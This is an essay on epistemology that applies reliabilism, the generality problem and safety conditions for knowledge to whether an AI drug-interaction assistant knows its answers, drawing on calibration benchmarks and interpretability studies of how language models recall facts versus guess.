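The assistant's overall accuracy can also fall even if it answers each kind of question as well as before. Rarely prescribed drugs made up 5% of the test questions. An assistant that is right on 80% of questions about those drugs and 98% of the rest would score about 97% on that test. In a specialist clinic where 30% of the questions are about those drugs, it would be right only about 93% of the time.

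Some reliabilists measure reliability in normal conditions instead of actual ones, so that the victim of a demon who fakes all her experiences is still justified in trusting her eyes. Eyesight is reliable when no demon interferes. Similarly, an assistant that consults a drug database might be justified in trusting it even after an intruder has secretly altered half the entries. That may be right about justification, but if the assistant happens to read an unaltered entry saying that two drugs interact, it would be odd to say it knows that they do.

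### Evidence that a user can have

Computational reliabilism offers the pharmacist grounds for trusting a system whose inner workings nobody fully understands. Durán and Formanek introduced it in 2018 for computer simulations, and Durán and Jongsma applied it to medical AI in 2021. As Grote and colleagues describe it, it draws on four sources of evidence that a reliable process produced an output:

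- Verification and validation, which include formal checks and scores on benchmarks.
- Robustness analysis, which tests the model under varied conditions.
- The history of successful and unsuccessful uses in the field.
- Expert knowledge, including whether the relevant experts trust the model.

The pharmacist could have all four sources. The testers might publish their results, repeat the test with questions from several hospitals, and keep a log of errors in use, and clinical pharmacologists might review the system. Grote and colleagues warn that the last two sources depend on the field having settled standards for using such models, and that AI is unsettling these standards in medicine and criminal justice. The system's accuracy also doesn't show whether clinicians make better decisions when they use it. Testing that ideally requires a randomised trial.

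These four sources justify the pharmacist in believing the answer, but not the assistant, which may have no access to the test results or the error log. Process reliabilism does not require the assistant to have such evidence, only that the process is in fact reliable. Many philosophers think the theory is wrong on this point.

### Reliable without any reason to think so

In 1980 Laurence BonJour imagined Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence for or against his having this power. Norman has a hunch that the US president is in New York, and he believes it. Keith Lehrer imagined Mr Truetemp, whose surgeon secretly implants an accurate thermometer during brain surgery. The device causes him to have thoughts about the temperature. He later finds himself thinking that it is exactly 74.5 degrees outside, and he believes this without checking.

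Reliable processes produced both beliefs, yet neither man seems to know. BonJour argues that Norman is irrational whether or not he believes he is clairvoyant. If he does, he has no reason for that belief. If he doesn't, he should see that he has no way of knowing where the president is, and give up his belief about it.

A language model resembles Truetemp in several ways. Engineers gave it its abilities, it did not observe them doing so, and in ordinary use it keeps no record of which of its past answers were right. It can say that two drugs interact without being able to trace the source of that claim.

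Goldman replied in 1986 that Norman has evidence against his belief. Norman should reason that if he were clairvoyant, he would have noticed by now, because he would keep having inexplicable beliefs that turned out to be true. He has noticed nothing like that, so he should conclude that he probably isn't clairvoyant. Truetemp likewise has good reason to think that he can't tell the temperature so precisely. On this view, both beliefs are unjustified because the men ignore evidence they already have, which the clause about better methods forbids.

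Beddor tests the diagnosis with Baby Norman, a clairvoyant infant who believes his father is in the kitchen. The baby is too young to have gathered any evidence about clairvoyance. Beddor is inclined to say the baby's belief is justified, though others may still find something wrong with it.

If Goldman is right, we need to ask what evidence a language model has about itself. Recent training text contains a lot about what language models get right and wrong. It gives an assistant little reason to doubt its answers about common drugs, but it includes many warnings that models make things up about obscure subjects. An assistant that has learned of these warnings and still confidently answers a question about a rarely prescribed drug is therefore in a worse position than Baby Norman and closer to the adult's.

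Other replies concern where an ability comes from and how it fits with the rest of the mind. Jack Lyons holds that a belief not inferred from others is justified only if it comes from a system that developed through learning and innate constraints. Truetemp's implant did not develop that way. John Greco requires the ability to be stable and well integrated with the believer's other dispositions. A language model meets both conditions better than Truetemp does. It learned to answer drug questions within the constraints of its architecture, and this ability comes from the same training and the same network as all its others, whereas a surgeon added Truetemp's implant to a mind that already worked.

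Goldman later proposed that people react to Norman as they do because they keep mental lists of processes they consider reliable or unreliable, and judge a belief by whichever entry its source resembles. Clairvoyance is like other powers on the unreliable list, so they reject Norman's belief even though he is always right in the story. If people do judge this way, their first reactions to whether an AI system knows something may mostly reflect what they have heard about chatbots, and are weak evidence about whether it does.

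Ernest Sosa replies by distinguishing two kinds of knowledge. Animal knowledge is true belief that comes from an ability to get such things right, and it requires no view about that ability. Reflective knowledge also requires the knower to grasp, through a further ability, that the belief has such a source. Norman can then have animal knowledge of where the president is, but he lacks reflective knowledge. The idea of animal knowledge fits dogs and toddlers, who seem to know where the food is. BonJour's supporters can answer that Norman, unlike a dog, can reflect, so his failure to do so counts against him.

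Language models can also produce assessments of their own reliability. If those assessments are accurate, a model has at least part of what reflective knowledge requires.

### How well confidence matches accuracy

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. If a system is perfectly calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. To measure the mismatch, researchers often sort answers into bands by confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

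ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |conf_b − acc_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in band b, N is the total number of answers, conf_b is the average confidence in the band, and acc_b is the share of its answers that are correct. A score of zero means perfect calibration.

A system can get a perfect calibration score without showing which of its answers are less reliable. *Reliabilist Epistemology* describes Goldman's example of someone who is right 70% of the time and has 70% confidence in every opinion. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the same point about language models. If the drug assistant attached 97% confidence to every answer, its calibration error on the test would be zero, but it would be 17 points overconfident about rarely prescribed drugs. If it instead gave 98% for common drugs and 80% for rare ones, its calibration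 error would be almost the same, and the pharmacist would have a useful warning about the rare ones.

The Brier score partly reflects this difference. It is the average of (c − z)², where c is the stated confidence and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The assistant that always states 97% confidence scores 0.029, and the more discriminating one scores 0.028. The gap is small because only one test question in twenty was about a rare drug.

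ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 new multiple-choice questions to 15 models and asked for a probability with each answer. Some questions required spatial reasoning or exact arithmetic. Others asked for such things as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter book, or the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. A human volunteer with internet access had one minute per question. The results included:

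| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 |

Guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence would give an expected Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. The best models did about as well as the volunteer, though one person is a small sample. On the unknowable questions, the best models were somewhat underconfident, stating 25% confidence but guessing right more often than that. Stronger models have since replaced those at the top of the table.

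Models are much worse at predicting whether they will solve hard problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometry that it had at least an even chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. After the researchers removed unsuitable entries, 87 remained. The model's forecasts averaged 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved 9 (10.3%). Letting the model choose the problems may explain part of the gap, because the ones it judges easiest will include many whose difficulty it has underestimated.

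Although the forecasts underestimated how hard the problems were overall, they gave some indication of which ones the model was more likely to solve. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance of success, compared with 5 of the other 70. A randomly chosen solved problem had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71% of the time, where 50% would be chance.

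The drug question is more like those in *ConfidenceBench*, because the assistant states its confidence in an answer it has already given. But good calibration on one set of questions may not carry over to another. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, reports that calibration can get worse after reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards good outputs. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) found no calibration figures in any of the model reports it examined.

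The assistant would have reflective knowledge that these two drugs interact only if its confidence matched its accuracy on questions like this one. An assistant that understood its record on rarely prescribed drugs would start only about 80% confident. It would need a further reason to become more confident, such as a search result or giving the same answer when the question is reworded.

### Success that comes from ability

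Sosa's account of animal knowledge requires a belief to be apt, meaning true because of the believer's ability. A true belief produced by a reliable process can fail to be apt. Sosa compares this to a skilled archer's good shot that one gust of wind blows off course and a second blows back onto the target. The arrow hits, but not because of the archer's skill. Likewise, the woman in the sheep case has good eyesight and a true belief, but her eyesight is not why the belief is true.

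*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) applies this idea to Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.5. In one task, the model tried to speed up ten small programs by changing how a compiler, the software that turns source code into machine instructions, handled them. In each round it received processor measurements, explained what was slowing the program down, chose one of 12 changes, and received the result. The second task was to improve the training of a small image classifier by choosing from 24 changes to its settings.

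An action counted as successful if it improved the outcome, and an explanation counted as successful if the measurement it named changed as predicted. With the compiler, 72% of actions and 41% of explanations succeeded, compared with 60% and 90% with the classifier. In one compiler case, the model predicted that its change would reduce the number of times the processor failed to find data in its fastest memory. The program ran up to 1.3% faster, but the rate of these failures stayed at about 22.2%.

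Chacón Sartori concludes that successes like this are accurate without being apt. This is premature, because "this change will speed up the program" and "it will do so by reducing memory failures" are different propositions, and a model could have the ability to get the first right but not the second. Chacón Sartori also describes experienced clinicians who can diagnose better than they can explain their diagnoses. A better test of ability would compare the model's choices with changes picked at random. If random changes also helped 72% of the time, the model would deserve no credit, but if they helped only 20% of the time, it probably would.

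The figures are also uncertain. Further compiler tests in the paper's appendix gave much lower average success rates for actions, 33% when the model was given five earlier rounds and 20% when it was given ten. The paper does not reconcile these rates with the 72%. A correct explanation could also count as a failure if its effect was too small to measure.

The same distinction applies to the drug answer. Suppose the assistant says the drugs interact because both depend on the same liver enzyme, when in fact one stops the kidneys from clearing the other. If it added the explanation after settling on the answer, the answer may still be true because of the assistant's ability to retain what medical texts report. But if it inferred the answer from the false claim about the enzyme, the answer is true by luck. Goldman's second rule would still count the answer as justified if the assistant was justified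 in believing the false claim, but Sosa would deny that it is knowledge. To find out which happened, the testers could correct the claim in the assistant's written reasoning and regenerate the answer several times. If the assistant now usually says the drugs don't interact, its original answer probably depended on the mistake.

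## Which process a single answer comes from

The events that produced the assistant's answer happened once, in one conversation, and something that happens only once has no success rate. To work out how reliable the process was, we have to count the answer together with others that came about in the same way. Philosophers call the general kind under which we count it a process type. The drug answer belongs to many process types, and their accuracy differs:

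| Process type | Share of answers that are right |
|---|---|
| Answering drug questions | 97% |
| Answering questions about rarely prescribed drugs | 80% |
| Answering this question in varied wording | 98% |
| Giving this one true answer | 100% |

Process reliabilism implies nothing about the answer until we know which type of process matters. This is the generality problem, which Goldman himself raised in 1979. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, argue that it is fatal. In their example, Smith looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree, and plainly knows that it is there. The process that produced her belief belongs to several types at once: seeing, judging a tree by the shape of its leaves, and even identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, because window glass is solid. People are usually very bad at the last of these, so if that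 type matters, her belief is unreliable.

Conee and Feldman think a solution must follow a general principle, so that nobody can pick types case by case to fit a verdict they already hold. It must also give plausible verdicts, and those verdicts must depend on reliability. Sorting beliefs by whether their evidence is good or bad might give plausible verdicts, but those verdicts would depend only on the evidence. Without a principle, a pharmacist who likes the assistant can cite 97% and a sceptic can cite 80%, and reliabilism gives neither of them a reason to reconsider.

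### Types from science

William Alston hoped that psychology would supply the principle. He thought that only one function, a mapping from features of experience to beliefs, is really at work when someone forms a belief. Conee and Feldman reply that when a pot of water boils at sea level, the same events are a case of boiling water at sea-level pressure, of boiling water, and of boiling a liquid, and all three are physically real. Likewise, Smith used both her ability to recognise maples and her broader ability to tell trees apart.

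The science of neural networks also describes processes at several levels. In *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, Beckmann (2026) argues that recalling a fact is one case of a more general operation, in which part of a network retrieves stored information in proportion to the activations it receives. On this view, an assistant that retrieves a drug interaction is recalling something about a drug, recalling a fact, and recalling a feature. These three types of process are all scientifically legitimate, and they could differ in accuracy.

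Choosing the narrowest type avoids this problem, but it makes some bad reasoning count as perfectly reliable. Suppose a type includes only events with all the same causes, from input to belief. Conee and Feldman imagine Jones, who counts the notches on a leaf, divides by six, gets nine, and concludes that the tree is an elm because he thinks nine is the magic number for elms. If only elm leaves look like that one, this exact process always leads to a true belief, so it counts as perfectly reliable. An assistant that said two drugs interact because their names have the same number of letters would also count as perfectly reliable, provided the drugs do interact.

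### The algorithm and its parameters

James Beebe proposed grouping beliefs into types by the algorithm that produced them and by every factor that changes the probability of a true belief. But a belief's truth is itself such a factor, so true beliefs form a separate type. Dutant and Olsson showed that, on this proposal, a belief is justified if and only if it is true.

In *Algorithm and Parameters*, Lyons keeps the algorithm but replaces Beebe's factors with parameters, which are psychological variables that affect processing in a lawlike way. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure. For example, one person might multiply by looking up the answer in a table and another by repeated addition. Parameters include how attention is distributed and how much contrast an image has. Truth is not a parameter, because it has no effect on how the mind processes anything.

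Lyons discusses a case much like the drug example, in which someone identifies all birds with one algorithm but, without knowing it, is far more accurate about some species than others. Lyons holds that all these beliefs are equally justified unless the processing differs in some general way. He compares this person to someone who "multiplies" by adding and so gets 2 × 2 = 4 right by a bad method. By the same reasoning, the assistant's answer would be grouped with all its other drug answers, with an accuracy of 97%, unless a drug's rarity changes how the network processes the question.

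The type could even be much broader. A language model puts every token through the same layers, whether the question is about drugs, chess or poetry, so one could say that it has a single algorithm for everything. On Lyons's test, recognising dogs and recognising cats share an algorithm if no damage could destroy the first ability while sparing the second.

Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, ran something close to this test. For each of 200 popular people and places, they looked for the single unit in a network that responded most strongly and consistently to prompts about it, and multiplied that unit's activation by a negative number. In Qwen2.5-7B, doing this to Barack Obama's unit cut a score for recalling facts about him from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. The effect was similarly selective for 131 of the 200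 units. Evidence from the other six models was weaker.

Applied strictly, Lyons's test would then assign facts about Obama to their own algorithm, and perhaps facts about each drug too. That seems wrong. Deleting one row of a multiplication table also destroys one answer and spares the rest, but Lyons treats looking things up in a table as one algorithm. The test has to distinguish damaging a procedure from deleting the information it uses, which is hard in a network because the same weights carry out the procedure and store the information. The experiment also used a negative multiplier, which reverses a unit's signal, whereas a lesion would only remove it.

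### Evidence, ordinary language and similar inputs

In Juan Comesaña's solution, the relevant type is believing that p on the basis of evidence E. If the assistant read a web page, the type is believing, on the basis of that page, that these two drugs interact. But these drugs do interact, so every belief of this type is true, even if the page is a forgery. We could let p stand for whatever a page reports, but then we would have to decide which pages to count. If the assistant answered from its weights, the question is not evidence for the answer, and it is unclear what else its evidence could have been.

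Other philosophers use the types of process that ordinary speakers have in mind. Martin Jönsson found that people describe the sources of beliefs in similar ways, with simple verbs such as "see" and "hear", and he and Erik Olsson use this agreement to choose the type. Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, applies the idea to a person who accepts an AI system's output, and expects people to say that she believes it "because the AI says so". That type covers all of the system's outputs, on every subject.

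A speaker might say that the assistant formed its belief by looking up the interaction, remembering it or guessing. These are sensible types of process, but the speaker could easily be wrong about which one applies. Conee and Feldman make this point with a birdwatcher who identifies a bird by its song. An onlooker wrongly assumes that she relied on a brief glimpse in bad light and denies that she knows what the bird is, but this mistake does not make her ignorant. Lyons adds that a theory can explain how people judge beliefs without identifying which beliefs are in fact justified.

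Buijsman prefers to keep the process type broad and measure its reliability over a smaller range of cases. One image classifier recognised vehicles perfectly in their usual positions but misclassified 97% of possible poses, taking an overturned school bus for a snowplough. People can still learn from such a system when the bus is upright. Buijsman therefore measures reliability only over cases in which the input resembles the actual one and the belief has the same content, such as "this image contains a dog".

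That content can be true of one photograph and false of the next, but "these two drugs interact" is true every time. We would have to include claims about similar pairs of drugs to avoid another automatic 100%. Pairs could be similar in their chemistry, in how often doctors prescribe them or in how much people have written about them, and each choice could give a different figure.

### Recalling and guessing

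Researchers can record every step of a network's computation, which nobody can do for Smith's brain. The computation still belongs to many types of process, so inspecting it can't by itself solve the generality problem. But inspection can show which of several plausible types it belongs to. For the drug answer, the most useful distinction is between recalling and guessing.

Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, looked for this distinction in GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models, all now very old. They gave the models short factual prompts to complete and sorted the completions. A completion that changed when the prompt was reworded counted as a guess. A consistent completion about an invented person counted as a heuristic, since the model had no facts to recall and must have used a cue such as a Korean-sounding name. A consistent, correct completion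 about a well-known subject, with no such cue, counted as exact recall.

The researchers then blocked the connections that carry information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt. In GPT-2 XL, this cut the probability of the model's completion by up to about 80% for exact recall and 40% for guesses, but had little effect for heuristics. A small classifier then sorted completions into these three groups and a fourth, ordinary text, using measurements of which internal states mattered. It was right 72% to 78% of the time, compared with 25% for chance. This is good evidence that the mechanisms differ, but the classifier would misclassify about a quarter of answers.

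The assistant gave the same answer in 196 of 200 trials, so by the standard of consistency it was not guessing. The answer could still have come from a heuristic. Several antifungal drugs whose names end in "-azole" interact with many other medicines, and an assistant that relied on the ending would say "yes" however the pharmacist worded the question. The testers could check for this by asking about a made-up drug whose name has the same ending.

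*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) examined wrong answers from two small models, using 12,293 prompts. The researchers blocked the connections from the subject's name to measure how much each answer depended on it. In LLaMA-3-8B, 1,406 wrong answers depended strongly on the name. For example, a model might give Chicago as Obama's birthplace because texts often mention the two together. The other 7,381 depended less on the name.

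Probes could easily tell correct answers from errors that did not come from a strong association. Given one of each, they ranked the pair correctly 91% to 93% of the time. For errors that did come from a strong association, the figure was only 58% to 69%, where chance is 50%. These errors also depended on the same parts of the network as correct recall.

This makes errors harder to detect, but it suits reliabilism, because a process type is supposed to include false beliefs as well as true ones. If internal mechanisms separated truth from error perfectly, each type based on them would contain only true beliefs or only false ones, which is the same problem Beebe's types have.

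We can use the counts to estimate how reliable recall was. LLaMA answered 3,506 prompts correctly, or 29%. If all of those were recalled, recall was right in 3,506 of 4,912 cases, or 71%. The true figure is probably lower. Cheang and colleagues did not sort the correct answers into recall and guesswork, but the cut-off for a strong association was the average among correct answers, so many correct answers must have fallen below it. If half did, recall was right only about 55% of the time.

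Popularity mostly affected how often the model used what it had stored. For the least popular subjects, 94% of answers were errors made without a strong association and 1% were errors made with one. For the most popular subjects, the figures were 34% and 14%. The assistant's 80% accuracy on rarely prescribed drugs might therefore be an average of two processes, neither of which is 80% accurate. Suppose it recalled answers to 320 of the 500 questions, getting 310 right, and guessed on the other 180, getting 90 right. Recall would be about 97% accurate and guessing 50%.

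The testers can't tell which process produced an answer just by asking the assistant whether it recognises a drug. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise 14% to 20% of invented names as belonging to specific people. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect such mistakes. If true statements are scattered at random among a vast number of plausible ones, a model with limited memory will tend to accept many false statements as facts.

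Current assistants are also much harder to look inside than GPT-2 XL. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) points out that most successful explanations of models' internal mechanisms come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. An assistant that searches the web and reasons at length may recall one fact, guess another and infer its answer from both.

### The same choice in statistics

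Statisticians face a similar choice, known as the reference class problem, when they estimate a probability for a single case. A 60-year-old smoker who runs marathons belongs to the classes of 60-year-olds, smokers and marathon runners, and each class has a different death rate. The problem also arises in machine learning because, as Grote and colleagues explain, a model's accuracy is the probability that it is right about a case drawn from a particular population.

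The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. For the drug answer, his advice favours the 500 questions about rarely prescribed drugs, where the assistant's 80% accuracy has a margin of error of about 3.5 points. If only five of those questions were about this drug and the assistant got four right, its true accuracy on that drug could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 99%.

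Reichenbach's rule is sensible for someone who has to estimate a risk, but it can't determine the process type. If it did, the testers could change whether the assistant's belief was justified by asking more questions about the drug, without changing the assistant. Reliabilists can, however, consider how the answer came about, which is the kind of information a death rate leaves out. This gives them a reason to count recalled answers together and leave guesses out, even if the testers don't yet know which are which.

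The pharmacist would still face this choice if we rejected reliabilism. Michael Bishop argues that every plausible theory of justification faces some version of the generality problem, because people sometimes defend a belief by saying that a reliable process produced it. A pharmacist who trusts the answer because of the assistant's test results has to decide which results are relevant.

### A verdict on the drug answer

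The answer counts as perfectly reliable under both the narrowest causal type and the literal reading of Comesaña's proposal. That result is worthless, because a coin toss that came up "yes" would count as perfectly reliable too. Under the type that ordinary speakers have in mind, the answer is reliable or unreliable only relative to a speaker.

Lyons's approach is the most promising, although its test for separating algorithms needs repair. The approach makes the process type depend on the mechanism that produced the answer, and the experiments on recall suggest that testers could identify that mechanism at least roughly. In the invented split above, recalled answers about rarely prescribed drugs are right about 97% of the time, and guesses are right half the time. Reliability requires well over half, so only recall counts as reliable. The original choice between 97% and 80% matters less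 than it seemed to, since both are well over half.

The 196 consistent answers are evidence that the assistant was not guessing. If it relied on the ending of the drug's name, it is only as reliable as the rule about endings, and the testers would have to measure the rule's reliability separately. The rule could be unreliable, because omeprazole, a common treatment for stomach acid, has the same ending and is not an antifungal.

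## Safety: whether the belief could easily have been false

If the assistant recalled the drug interaction, and its recall is right 97% of the time, a reliable process produced its answer. The answer could still be true by luck, as in the sheep case. The safety condition is meant to rule out such luck, but its defenders disagree about how much error it allows.

### Three definitions of safety

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* compares the best-known versions:

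- Ernest Sosa (1999): if the subject were to believe p, p would be true. On his reading, p must be true in every close case in which the subject believes it by the same method.
- Timothy Williamson (2000): someone who knows could not easily have been wrong in a similar case. No close case may contain a false belief, and similar beliefs formed in similar ways count too.
- Duncan Pritchard (2005): the belief must be true in nearly all the close cases in which the subject forms it in the same way. From 2007 he required it to be true in all of the very closest cases and in most of the others.

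Williamson thinks nobody can tell which cases are similar enough without using their judgements about who knows what. Bogardus (2012), in *Knowledge Under Threat*, points out that this makes Williamson's version of safety immune to counterexamples. It also means that Williamson's version can't settle whether a machine knows something, because people who disagree about that will disagree about which cases are similar enough.

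*In defence of modest anti-luck epistemology* (Pritchard, 2012) bases its version of the safety condition on an account of luck. A man is lucky if a sniper's bullet misses him by a few feet, and luckier if it misses by an inch, because less would have had to change for it to hit him. Similarly, a false belief in a very close case rules out knowledge, while one in a more distant case may not.

All three versions hold the method fixed. A pharmacist who looked up an interaction in a good reference book might easily have asked a careless colleague instead, but this doesn't make her belief unsafe, because she did not rely on the colleague. It is less clear what counts as the same method. Suppose someone looks at a pencil on a desk and then backs away until it is a blur. If looking from nearby and from far away were one method, she would not know the pencil was there even when she stood beside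 it, since she could easily have been too far away to tell. Williamson therefore describes methods in fine detail. He accepts that safety faces the generality problem, just as reliability does.

### How safety differs from sensitivity

Safety was a response to an older condition, sensitivity, which Robert Nozick proposed in 1981. A belief is sensitive if one would not have held it, by the same method, had it been false. With B(p) for "the subject believes p", ¬ for "not", and □→ for "if the first were so, the second would be so", the two conditions are:

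Safety (Sosa): B(p) □→ p

Sensitivity: ¬p □→ ¬B(p)

These are not equivalent, although they look it, because swapping and negating the two halves of a conditional of this kind can change whether it is true. In David Lewis's example, Boris stays away from a party to avoid Olga. "If Boris had gone, Olga would still have gone" can be true while "If Olga had not gone, Boris would still not have gone" is false, because Boris would have gone if Olga had stayed at home.

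Sensitivity depends on what a person would believe in the closest case where the belief is false, however remote that case is. Requiring it would therefore rule out some ordinary knowledge. In an example of Sosa's that Pritchard uses, Ernie drops a bag of rubbish down a well-maintained chute that has never failed, and believes a moment later that the bag is in the basement. He surely knows this. But he would have believed it even if the bag had snagged, so his belief is insensitive. It is still safe, because the bag could not easily have snagged.

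A belief can also be sensitive but unsafe. Alvin Goldman imagined a woman, Mary, whose unreliable thermometer happens to show her correct temperature of 38 degrees. In the closest case in which her temperature is different, her son distracts her and she forms no belief about it, so her belief is sensitive. In another close case, nobody distracts her and she believes a wrong reading from the thermometer, so her belief is unsafe.

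Whether the drug assistant's belief is sensitive depends on where its answer came from. If it says the drugs interact only because one name ends in "-azole", its belief is not sensitive, because the name would have been the same, and so would the answer, even if the drugs didn't interact. If it learned the answer from trials of these two drugs, its belief is probably sensitive, because the trial results would have been different without an interaction.

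### The lottery ticket and the fake barns

Suppose two people each hold a losing ticket in a lottery with odds of a million to one. After the draw, one concludes from the odds alone that she has lost, and the other reads the result in a careful newspaper. Most people say that only the newspaper reader knows she has lost, although newspapers surely misprint results more often than once in a million.

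Pritchard explains this by distinguishing closeness from probability. The first woman's belief would have been false if just a few coloured balls had fallen differently. The newspaper reader's belief would have been false only if someone had entered the wrong numbers despite taking care, and several editors had missed the mistake.

A program can be highly accurate just by always giving the likelier answer. Suppose only one pair of drugs in a thousand interacts, and a program answers "no" whenever it is asked whether two drugs interact. It is right 99.9% of the time, but it doesn't know that any particular pair is safe to take together.

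Critics doubt that closeness explains the difference. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a glitch in a typesetting machine seems a smaller change than seven balls dropping into the right slots. *Safety, The Lottery Puzzle, and Misprinted Lottery Results* (2009) argues that neither Pritchard's original principle nor his revised one solves the puzzle, and *Lotteries, Possible Worlds, and Probability* (2022) argues that closeness has no advantage over probability here. Dodd argues in *Safety, Skepticism, and Lotteries* that any version of safety strict enough to explain why the ticket holder doesn't know would also rule out most of what people think they know.

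Williamson defends the separation of safety from probability by appealing to how people use the word "safe". Someone who was shot was not safe from being shot, however small the risk had been. Someone who is safe from being shot by each possible attacker is safe from being shot, whereas many small risks can add up to a large one. Safety therefore behaves like the absence of any close danger rather than a low probability of danger. This is a good argument about the word, but it leaves open which dangers are close.

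The fake barn case supports the safety condition more strongly. A man driving through the countryside sees a barn and believes it is a barn. He is right, but most of the apparent barns in the area are painted fronts that look real from the road. Unlike the woman in the sheep case, he is looking at the object that makes his belief true, and his eyes are working well. Many philosophers still deny that he knows it is a barn, because he could easily have been looking at a fake. Others, including Sosa in his later work, think he does.

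An assistant that searches the web can form a true belief that could easily have been false. Suppose most pages about a rarely prescribed drug are forgeries, but the assistant happens to open the one genuine page and reports it accurately. Its answer is true, but it could easily have opened a forged page and believed that instead. The safety condition therefore explains what is wrong with the answer, which reliability in normal conditions doesn't.

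### Truths that could not have been false

Twelve times thirteen is 156 in every possible case, so nobody can falsely believe that it is. On Sosa's version of safety, any belief that it is 156 is therefore trivially safe, however the believer formed it. Zhao, in *A Dilemma for Globalized Safety*, discusses Pritchard's example of a man who multiplies 12 by 13 on a broken calculator that displays numbers at random and happens to show 156. His belief could not have been false, but he doesn't know the answer.

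To fix this, Pritchard counts every belief that the same method could easily have produced. The calculator could easily have shown 157, and the man would have believed that, so his actual belief is unsafe.

A belief that could not have been false can still be a lucky guess. Suppose that the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is true, and that a student tossed a coin to decide whether to believe it. The coin came up "true", so the student formed a belief that could not have been false. But the same toss could easily have led the student to believe that the hypothesis was false.

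*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, an article in Understanding AI, reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in November 2026, found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Someone who believes the hypothesis because the proof passed this check has a safe belief. Lean would have rejected a proof with an invalid step, so this method would not easily have produced a false belief about this theorem or any other.

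The checker matters because the proof is so long. A person who worked through 17 million steps, with a one-in-a-million chance of a slip at each, would make about 17 slips on average and almost certainly at least one. John Hawthorne and Maria Lasonen-Aarnio used long deductions like this as an objection to safety. If an error somewhere is very likely, it seems one could easily have happened, even when every step is in fact correct. Williamson replies that someone who makes each step safely knows the conclusion, whatever the odds were at the start. A computer checker makes the dispute much less pressing, because its chance of a slip at each step is much lower.

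The drug answer raises a similar difficulty, although facts about drugs are not necessary truths. The two drugs interact in every close case, so on Sosa's version the belief that they interact is safe even if the assistant guessed at random. The 4 wrong answers in 200 trials can count against safety only if we also consider the false belief that the drugs do not interact.

We then have to decide which other beliefs to include. In an example Zhao takes from Sven Bernecker, Mia walks into a soccer bar and asks a customer how a match ended. He tells her, correctly, that it was a tie. The customers are reliable about who won but often wrong about exact scores, and he could easily have given her a score instead. Mia still seems to know that the match was a tie. *Knowledge, Safety, and Questions* proposes counting only false answers to the same question, which gives the right result if "Who won?"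 and "What was the score?" are different questions.

This proposal also fits the 4 wrong answers, since they answer the pharmacist's own question. But it is too weak when an assistant relies on the ending of a drug's name. The assistant's answer would count as safe because it would give the same true answer to this question every time, even though the same rule could easily mislead it about the next drug. Pritchard's version handles this case better, provided the method is "going by the ending of the name".

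Zhao argues that no choice of which beliefs to count gives the right verdict in every case. Suppose Roger's friend Novak falsely believes that the British intelligence service MI6 keeps brains in vats and feeds them artificial experiences. To hide this, Novak tells Roger that MI6 does no such thing. Roger's belief is true by luck, but it is hard to find a false belief about MI6 that he could easily have formed, because nobody has the technology to do this and Novak is reliable about everything else. A defender of safety could reply that Roger probably also believes, falsely, that Novak means what he says, and count that belief. But then the pupils of a creationist who teaches evolution well would also fail to know what she taught them, because they could easily have formed the false belief that she accepted it herself. *Pritchard's Epistemology and Necessary Truths* (2024) also argues that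 Pritchard's version of safety still has a problem with necessary truths.

### Whether there can be knowledge without safety

Several philosophers have described cases in which someone seems to know something although their belief is unsafe:

- Ram Neta and Guy Rohrbaugh imagine someone drinking pure water beside a person who has just won a lottery. Had she lost, she would have slipped an undetectable toxin into the glass. The drinker seems to know that the water is pure.
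- Comesaña (2005), in *Unsafe knowledge*, imagines a guest asking Judy the way to a party at Andy's house. She correctly sends him down the left road. If he had looked like Michael, whom the host wants to avoid, she would have said the same but phoned Andy, who would have moved the party. The guest had nearly come disguised as Michael.
- Christoph Kelp imagines a man whose enemy wants him to believe that it is 8:22 when he comes downstairs, and is ready to tamper with the clock. The man happens to come down at exactly 8:22, so the enemy leaves the clock alone.

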